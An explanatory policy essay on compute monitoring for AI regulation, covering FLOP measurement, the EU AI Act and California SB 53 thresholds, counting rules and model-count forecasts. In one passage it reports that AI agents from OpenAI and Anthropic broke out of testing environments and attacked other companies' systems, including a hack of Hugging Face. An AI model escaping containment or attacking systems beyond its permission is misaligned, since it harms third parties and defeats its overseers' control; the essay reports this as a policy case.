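# Compute monitoring standards for AI governance: how to specify them, how to measure compute, and what past cases show

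## What compute monitoring is and what a standard has to settle

Compute monitoring is the measuring, reporting and checking of the computation that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments care about it because several of them now use the amount of training computation to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites a Michigan bill among other drafts that tie duties to cost or computation. A compute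 monitoring standard sets the rules for calculating how much computation a model used and for letting someone other than the developer check the figure.

### An amount of work and a speed

The word "compute" has two meanings. It can mean hardware, as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses it for specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In threshold laws it means an amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of those operations a chip can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

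Writers often confuse the total number of operations with the number of operations per second. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives California's threshold as 10^26 "FLOPS", which many engineers read as a speed. This mistake would be serious in a statute, because a rule about speed would cover anyone who owns a fast enough computer, whatever they do with it.

The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A cluster is a group of accelerators connected by a fast network so they can work on one job together. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says a frontier training run needs 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs.

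Turning chips, speed and hours into FLOP takes one multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the smallest case: one Nvidia A100, an older accelerator with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. That figure assumes peak speed throughout, which no real job reaches, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. So the sum needs a utilisation figure, the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out the version a cloud provider would use: peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators. Suppose 10,000 A100s run for 100 days at 40% utilisation (a value picked for illustration):

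3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 s × 10,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just over the European threshold. At 35% utilisation, the same chips running for the same 100 days would perform 9.4 × 10^24 operations, just under it.

The run also amounts to 24 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one accelerator in use or reserved for one hour. GPU-hours are easier to log than FLOP because nobody has to estimate utilisation, but an old chip does far less arithmetic in an hour than a new one. Analysts therefore often convert a mixed fleet into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia accelerator.

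Some rules target capacity on purpose. A US export rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set processing capacity to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts that limit at roughly 760 H100s. To apply the rule, an official mainly has to know how much capacity serves which customers. What the chips compute matters for a narrow exclusion, which Dechert describes as covering certain non-generative commercial recommender systems.

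### The stages of making a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called an architecture. Training adjusts the parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text or other data. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on narrower examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Models produce text in tokens, which are pieces often shorter than a word.

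The stages use very different amounts of compute, and the proportions are shifting. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, with about 14% in the largest case they knew of outside a small robotics model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. But the paper treats scaling up reinforcement learning as a major new route to better models, and says the field has no standard recipe for it comparable to the one for pre-training. Anyone drafting a standard now should therefore be wary of treating post-training compute as negligible.

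Inference takes little compute per answer. Barnett points out that a model that needed tens of thousands of GPUs for training can run on a few. But over the life of a popular model, inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*. AI companies also run a lot of inference internally, using models to write code, produce training data for their successors and generate the practice attempts used in reinforcement learning, so the line between running a model and training one is blurred.

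### Why regulators look at compute

Compute monitoring is appealing largely because it can begin before a model exists, whereas a regulator can't test a model's capabilities until it has been trained. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can, at little expense, estimate training compute before training starts and calculate it before release. They add that an outside party, such as a cloud provider, can confirm the figure without seeing trade secrets. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold keeps universities and small firms out of scope.

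Compute also depends on physical hardware, which is harder to copy or hide than training data and algorithms. Barnett describes a supply chain in which a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and in which most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs are detectable because they draw a lot of power, and that governments can restrict access to chips through export controls and licences. Large clusters are also slow to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes sites of more than a gigawatt as multi-year projects, and gives Meta's Hyperion cluster a lead time of four to five years.

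For now the hardware is scarce even for those who can pay. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Several frontier developers told Albergotti (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, 2026) that they feared they had not secured enough chips, power or data-centre leases. This scarcity probably helps a monitor a little, because a company that is short of chips has its own reasons to track carefully who uses them.

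Compute is worth monitoring because it is related to what models can do. The evidence comes from scaling laws, the relationships researchers have found between training compute and a model's error rate on data it has not seen. More compute, along with more data and more parameters, lowers the error fairly smoothly and predictably. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and reveal little about the model itself. Either way, a regulator who knows the FLOP count can predict a model's error rate much better than its specific abilities.

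Compute is also a loose proxy for capability because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, and any standard has to allow for this from the start. Barnett cites estimates of the reduction that range from 3× to 60× a year, and the two ends of that range imply different policies. At 3× a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and revising the threshold can keep it current. At 60× a year, the same capability takes less than 3 × 10^22 FLOP in two years, and a fixed threshold is out of date within months.

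A model can also gain capability after the training run that the law counts. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise capability as much as a 5× to 20× increase in training compute would. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds gains during use, when a model reasons for longer, samples many answers or works with tools and memory. He suggests, without reporting a measurement, that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass may take only 10^24 with heavy inference.

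Ansari concludes that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. He is right, and I think most defenders of thresholds would agree. They can defend thresholds without claiming that it does.

Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and want to use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. Ansari also keeps thresholds as a pre-screen. The remaining dispute is over how many dangerous models the filter lets through. The Carnegie Endowment points out that DeepSeek's 2025 models fell below California's threshold, although US government testing found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable American models. This vulnerability is a weakness in safeguards, which FLOP counts don't measure.

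### Who holds which facts

The developer designs and trains the model, so it has the code and data and knows the model's dimensions and the purpose of every job. The developer is therefore the first source of information under nearly every existing rule.

Many developers rent their accelerators from a cloud provider (also called a compute provider). Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that these firms could serve as record keepers and verifiers because they already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. A provider can probably use this information to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate the compute consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot tell what data went into the model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

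The data-centre operator runs the building, power supply and cooling, and may also be the cloud provider. The chip maker has sales records, the natural starting point for counting how much hardware exists. The regulator, which under the AI Act is the European Commission, receives reports and can act on them. An auditor is an outside party that checks a company's figures against its records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants auditors to verify regular company reports on how much compute goes to research, safety work and customers.

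These roles overlap. Google, for example, develops models, designs accelerators and rents out computing power. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that a company should not be able to avoid a duty that applies to cloud providers by classifying its own use of computing power as internal.

### A threshold is only the first part

A legal threshold is an amount of compute that triggers a legal duty. A measurement standard specifies how to calculate a training run's compute for comparison with that threshold, precisely enough that two competent people would get the same answer. A monitoring system consists of the records, instruments and inspectors used to check whether the reported figures are true and whether anyone has failed to report.

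Many laws include the threshold but not the other two. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found no standardised method for measuring training compute. They did not think the details were critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year and would soon put frontier models well past any threshold. That reasoning is fair for a model at ten times the threshold, but it doesn't help the developer in the example above, whose run falls above or below the threshold depending on five percentage points of utilisation.

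Checks on reported compute are weaker still. In *Hardware-Level Governance*, Ansari reviewed the AI Act, a 2023 US executive order (since revoked), and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements. He found that all three relied on companies' own reports, with no independent technical way to confirm the compute figures.

Compute can also be monitored without setting a threshold for any single model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all the GPU-hours it uses, convert them into a common unit and publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, after a third-party audit. Barnett's plan is for governments that want to be able to halt AI development altogether, so it needs nearly every available measure: a ban on training above a threshold, large clusters only in monitored data centres, tracking of new chips from the factory, and inspection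 by rival states. He accepts that a regime built on legal liability or on safety reports from companies could work with much less. Accuracy matters more for a treaty between rivals, which a single wrong figure might end, than for a notification rule, which can still work with a few errors.

### The questions a standard has to answer

Whatever its ambition, a drafter meets roughly the same questions in roughly this order.

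1. What does the rule measure, and above what amount does a duty begin? Training FLOP, the speed of a cluster and a company's total GPU-hours are all candidates, and they catch different people.
2. Which operations count? Pre-training is the easy part. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, failed runs and the generation of artificial training data all need a decision.
3. How does the developer calculate the figure? It can work from the model's design or from chips and time, and the standard has to say how much error is acceptable. A rule that covers a whole company also needs a way to assign every GPU-hour to a use.
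4. Who reports, to whom and when? A report before training gives a regulator time to act, but it rests on a forecast.
5. Who checks the figure, and with what evidence? An auditor who reads the company's own logs depends on those logs being honest, so a stricter regime will want measurements that the operator does not control.
6. How does anyone find hardware that nobody declared? Perfect accounts for ten data centres say nothing about an eleventh.
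7. How does the rule change? SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to report every year from 2027 on whether its definitions still fit. The direction of change is not obvious, either. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while evidence that the models above it pose little risk is a reason to raise it.

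## Choosing the unit and the threshold

A drafter should settle the purpose of the rule first, because it determines which unit fits and how serious a mistake would be. California's legislators wrote SB 53 to make large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. CalMatters, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), describes the law as a compromise that focuses on transparency rather than regulatory control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with the much harder aim of preventing certain training runs altogether. Both texts use training FLOP per model as the unit, but SB 53 applies above 10^26, while MIRI's prohibition starts at 10^24.

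### The unit

Most laws on frontier AI use training FLOP per model as their unit. This suits a rule about what a single model might be able to do, but works badly when the danger comes from many medium-sized jobs that are individually unremarkable.

Cluster capacity suits a rule that inspectors must enforce without seeing the developer's code, since they can count the chips in a building. It also limits training compute indirectly, through time. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI gives 16 H100s as the size at which monitoring of a cluster begins, and calculates that 16 of them would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That result assumes the chips run at their peak speed throughout:

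10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 s ≈ 730 days

At 40% utilisation the same run would take five years. Detection is the weak point, and MIRI concedes that nobody can reliably monitor clusters this small.

Company-wide compute suits a rule about the pace of a company's research. California's government is now interested in this unit because it worries about AI systems that design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. That work consists of thousands of experiments, so a per-model threshold could miss all of it. One recommendation in the state's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November 2026, would make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Wiblin writes in *California has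 a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could also cap that amount, but neither idea is law.

A threshold can be set in dollars, a unit that accountants already understand. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning passed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million at the average market price of cloud computing. But a fixed dollar limit can loosen without a vote as chips improve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. At that rate, if the price of a chip stayed level, $10 million would buy about twelve times as much computation after five years. Some drafters may want the rule to loosen this way, but they should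 choose that deliberately.

Revenue is the easiest unit to check but the least connected to any model. A new laboratory with billions in investment and no customers has no revenue. As a second test, revenue keeps small firms out. SB 53 limits its category of "large frontier developer" to companies that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. They then raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis.

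### The thresholds in force and proposed

The figures below trigger different consequences, so they are not rival estimates of where danger begins. The European Commission's guidelines, for instance, use 10^23 FLOP only as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines on the AI Act | 10^23 FLOP, with a test of what the model can generate | Indicates a general-purpose model | In use |
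| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reporting | In force |
| New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois | Laws similar to SB 53 | Transparency and incident reporting | Enacted; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposal for a US federal law | 10^25 FLOP | Federal safety rules | Proposed |
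| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP | Declaration, advance approval and monitoring | Proposed |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Prohibition | Proposed |

MIRI's prohibition would forbid repeating the training runs that produced some models people already use. Its staff estimate the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at about 5 × 10^24. They don't claim that these models, or even today's much larger ones, pose the dangers that concern them. Existing models would stay legal, and the treaty allows for exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

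MIRI argues for such a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligent system or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws don't help much, because they hold only for fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving quickly. MIRI also expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. By then, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is roughly the compute used to train the two models above.

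A higher threshold is easier to enforce, because a run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one on 1,000. MIRI's staff acknowledge this but give it little weight. They still chose to start monitoring at 10^22 rather than lower, so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross the threshold by accident.

### Two kinds of error

Any threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. Moving it reduces one error but increases the other. Where to set it depends on how burdensome the duty it triggers is.

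Suppose a regulator is thinking of lowering a threshold. Let p be the share of the newly covered models that are dangerous, B the harm that oversight prevents, on average, for each dangerous model it covers, and c the cost of the duty for each covered model. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

p × B > c

As a hypothetical example, if a disclosure duty costs $1 million per model and covering a dangerous model prevents $1 billion of harm, the lower threshold is worthwhile when more than one in a thousand of the newly covered models is dangerous. If the duty is a ban, and each banned model would have been worth $500 million to the world, more than half of them must be dangerous to justify the lower threshold.

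Given these numbers, a transparency law should have a lower threshold than a ban, but MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10^24 and California's transparency law at 10^26. MIRI's threshold is still consistent with this reasoning, because its staff think the harm at stake is the loss of human control over AI, which makes B enormous. California's threshold is harder to defend this way. Its legislators may have set a high number because they wanted to regulate few companies, regardless of the balance of errors.

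The calculation leaves out the regulator's own capacity. An office that can read thirty safety frameworks a year gains little from receiving three hundred, so a drafter also needs to know how many models a given threshold will cover.

### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning tried to forecast this in April 2025 in three steps. They first projected the world's total compute for AI, assuming it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, based on the historical record, and 3.4, from a separate forecast, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.

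They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest one. Because the size of the largest model is uncertain, they let its share of the year's training compute vary between about 5% and 50%. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities and counted the models above each threshold.

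The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The early counts fit the forecast well. The forecast gives 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI had found 24. By April 2025 Epoch's count had reached about 30, with two models above 10^26. Six more models in three and a half months is a pace of about 21 a year, which would have brought the total to 45 at the end of 2025, the forecast's median.

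This agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. Kumar and Manning fixed the size of the largest model of 2024 at its known value, which helps the forecast for that year. They also tested the method on 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count inside the 90% interval, but they had derived the pattern from data that included those years. The intervals are also wide. For models above 10^24 FLOP in 2022, the interval ran from 3 to 10, and the actual count was 8.

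The totals also differ from the number of models a law would cover. A European count would exclude models released only in China, and perhaps image and video generators. It might add models that other companies have modified. Epoch's database lists only notable models, so Kumar and Manning expect their medians to be somewhat low.

The difference between two rows matters more to a drafter than any single entry. Using the median estimates, a threshold of 10^25 would cover 53 more models than one of 10^26 at the end of 2026. At the invented figure of $1 million per model, disclosure for those 53 would cost $53 million, a small sum for this industry. The difficulty comes later, because by 2028 the lower threshold would cover 165 models and the number added each year would still be rising.

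A regulator could keep its workload steady by tying the threshold to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The regulator could set the reference model once every three months so that developers know which threshold applies.

A threshold set relative to the largest model rises whenever a company trains a bigger one. If the largest model grew from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a new model at 5 × 10^25 would drop out of scope, even though it would be as capable as one that was covered before. A relative threshold makes sense if the risk lies in being ahead of everyone else, for example in capabilities that nobody has learned to defend against. But if the risk depends on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with others, dangerous models will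 gradually fall out of regulation as the threshold rises.

### The Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If his figure follows the counting rule in SB 53, those models are not "frontier models" under the California law, even though its drafters intended the term to cover models at the frontier of AI development and plainly had Anthropic in mind, among other companies.

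He gave no totals for individual models, so it is unclear which models "most" covers. A company that releases one very large model and four small ones could truthfully make the same statement, and it would be no surprise that the small ones fall below the threshold. The statement would be much stronger evidence against the 10^26 figure if it included Anthropic's strongest models of the year.

McCandlish also didn't say how he counted compute, so an outsider can't tell whether he meant a total for pre-training alone or one that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as SB 53 requires. The pre-training total could fall below 10^26 while the legal total fell above it.

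Anthropic can still fall under SB 53 despite the disclosure. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so one sufficiently large model is enough. The gap is in the duties that apply to each model. The later Assembly analysis records that legislators, while narrowing the bill, excluded models that don't meet the compute threshold. This exclusion applies regardless of the developer.

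The figure also bears on Kumar and Manning's forecast, which has a median of 17 models crossing 10^26 in 2026 alone. The true number may be lower if one of the leading developers kept most of its releases below that amount, but one company's unaudited statement isn't enough to establish this.

### Sacks's objection to 10^25

Anthropic wants a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised it on 30 November 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* paraphrases him as saying that leading frontier models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Rules intended for the most advanced systems would therefore also reach developers of much weaker ones. Compliance has fixed costs, which a rich laboratory can absorb more easily than a small rival, so the proposal would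 favour companies like Anthropic.

McCandlish's figure is the best reply to the first half of this argument. If the largest models take 10^27 FLOP and most of Anthropic's take less than 10^26, a threshold close to the largest run would miss most of the models that a leading company releases. Sacks's comparison shows that 10^25 FLOP is far below the maximum, but not that models at that level are harmless.

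The second half of the argument is stronger. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so at the same price per FLOP a 10^25 run costs around ten million. Hobbyists and most universities couldn't afford that, but a start-up with one good funding round could, and a permanent compliance team would be a real burden for it.

A revenue test like California's would remove most of the problem, since a start-up of that size has far less than $500 million in sales. But it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that gives away a powerful model and earns almost nothing. A drafter who shares Sacks's concern could instead lighten the duty for small companies, requiring them to report only the model's existence and its test results.

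### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Whether to use compute at all is an older dispute than which number to choose. In the best-known case against compute thresholds, made in 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds as governments had designed them would probably fail to reduce risk. Even MIRI's staff, who rely heavily on thresholds, cite her on problems described above: data and algorithms improve, models gain capabilities after pre-training, and there is no agreed way to count FLOP.

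Newsom similarly objected to SB 1047 because he thought it targeted all large models when it should have targeted risky models of every size, according to Jackson (2025) in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. The experts he then convened agreed that a law should also consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint", roughly how widely people use it.

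Heim and Koessler accept most of Hooker's premises and defend compute only as a first filter, so the dispute is about how many dangerous models that filter misses.

The evidence from 2026 favours Hooker on the specific number, since a filter set at 10^26 appears to miss most of that year's models from one of the world's leading developers. Heim and Koessler's general idea remains viable because a filter at 10^25 might have caught them. McCandlish's statement doesn't show whether it would have, since it gives only an upper limit for most of the models.

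The year's most alarming AI incidents are weaker evidence about compute than they may appear. CalMatters reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other companies' systems. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold seems to be the law's definition of a reportable incident, which requires deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", so a lower FLOP threshold would not have changed the state's answer.

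The incidents suggest that compute identifies companies better than it identifies models. The agents came from two of the largest developers, which any plausible threshold would single out, but it is much less clear which of their models exceeded 10^26. A drafter can therefore let one large training run bring a company under the law, then apply the duties to all its models above a much lower threshold. This would cover the large developers' medium-sized models without covering the small developers Sacks worries about.

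### Capability-based and combined triggers

An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. US Executive Order 14409 uses a capability-based trigger. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes another for AI research. The government would specify the point at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would push it to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work.

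MIRI's staff would also prefer to regulate capability directly, but tests come only after training, which may be too late for the dangers they have in mind. Test results also often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use, and testers may not draw out everything it can do. A developer can plan a run to stay below a FLOP threshold more confidently than it can plan one to end just short of a dangerous ability.

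A capability trigger also gives great power to whoever runs the tests. If the developer runs them, it decides whether the law applies to it. But outside auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing, Jefferson Public Radio reports. California's expert group therefore suggested that the state might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own.

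Most laws combine several tests, and how the tests are joined matters more than how many there are. Requiring all of them narrows a law's scope, while accepting any one of them widens it. SB 53's heavier duties require both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so a model that misses either threshold avoids them. In the EU, the European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above that threshold. An alternative test like this can cover models that the compute threshold misses, provided the regulator has staff who notice them.

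A long list of criteria covers companies that a shorter one would miss, but it is also risky because each item needs its own definition, and a company's lawyers will examine all of them. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, has criteria that include training above 10^26 FLOP, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, a valuation above $10 billion and more than 500 AI employees. It also has a separate requirement about the systems' capabilities.

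The better combination is for the regulator to use forecasts of training compute to choose which runs to watch, then use capability tests during and after training to decide which models need stricter treatment.

### Revising the number

The EU and California use different methods to keep their thresholds current. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Kumar and Manning note that the Commission can raise or lower the figure.

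California's procedure is weaker. SB 1047 would have had a state agency update its definition of a covered model every year by regulation. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, which must then pass a new law. The legislators who narrowed the bill also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish spoke.

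*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider. The department's recommendations should let developers find out early and easily whether the law covers them, and let outsiders verify the answer. These criteria favour a fixed FLOP number over a capability test or a threshold tied to the largest model. The department must also align with any federal definition, as far as this fits the law's purposes. If Congress adopted Anthropic's 10^25 FLOP threshold, California would have a strong reason to follow.

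The recommendations of November 2026 could make the 10^26 figure less important. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. If the Legislature applied them to every AI company, some duties would no longer depend on compute, and the threshold would only decide which companies face additional duties. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

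Whoever can revise the threshold has to decide what to keep constant, such as the capability of the models it covers or their number. If it is meant to keep covering models of the same capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve, from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years in the earlier example of a threefold yearly gain. Keeping the number of models roughly constant would instead mean raising it to about 10^27 over the same period, since Kumar and Manning's median estimates are 24 models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. A law that only requires the regulator to keep the threshold "up to date" permits either change.

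## Deciding which operations count

Suppose a developer uses 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model and 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It uses another 1.0 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes, and 8.0 × 10^25 for experiments and abandoned runs. Whether a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers the model depends on which of these amounts the developer has to count.

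| Operations counted | Running total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.70 × 10^26 | No |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 0.95 × 10^26 | No |
| Plus synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Plus experiments and abandoned runs | 1.85 × 10^26 | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. If the law leaves the counting rule vague, the developer gets to choose the row.

### Four counting rules

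The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of major technology companies, leaves out several kinds of computation that don't end up in the final model.

Under an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. This rule applies to the 10^25-operation threshold for systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

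Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the compute count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier propose the widest count, as part of seven principles:

1. Count all the cost and compute that the developer spends on the project before the final system exists.
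2. Leave out whatever went into resources that already existed and were openly available.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the duty. Machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is the reverse, so a developer could stay under a single threshold by switching between them.
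7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | *Practical Principles* | European Commission | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | No separate rule | Count | Count, but leave out the training of reward models | Count |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Count | Count, unless the data is publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
| Training of a "teacher" model | Not mentioned | Count, unless the teacher was openly available | Leave out | Not mentioned |
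| Experiments and abandoned runs | Leave out discarded branches | Count; basic research is a grey area | Leave out if they helped only through what people learned | Not mentioned |
| Recomputed operations | Leave out | Count | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Merged or reused models | Count if the developer also trained them jointly | Count, except open models that already existed | Count | Count the original run and later modifications |
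| Safety work | Not mentioned | Leave out if it only reduces risk | Leave out testing, count training | No exemption |
| Inference after release | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |

On the most natural reading of SB 53, the hypothetical model's total is 0.95 × 10^26 operations, so the law doesn't apply. But the statute doesn't define "original training run". If a court counted generating the data as part of that run, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the law would apply. The Forum's brief has the same ambiguity.

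Under the Commission's rule, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP if the synthetic data is private. This doesn't change the result in Europe, because every total in the first table is far above the 10^25 threshold, but it would change the result in California if the state adopted the rule, because its threshold is 10^26. Under the seven principles, the total is 1.85 × 10^26. To get below California's threshold, the developer would have to justify exempting more than 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than it used for all its experiments and abandoned runs.

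### Why the older rules have weakened

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. A rule that counted pre-training and little else therefore captured nearly all training compute. Since then, developers have come to rely on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and much heavier post-training. They can also produce a capable model with little new training by fine-tuning or enlarging an existing one, which creates a legal gap if the law counts only the new training.

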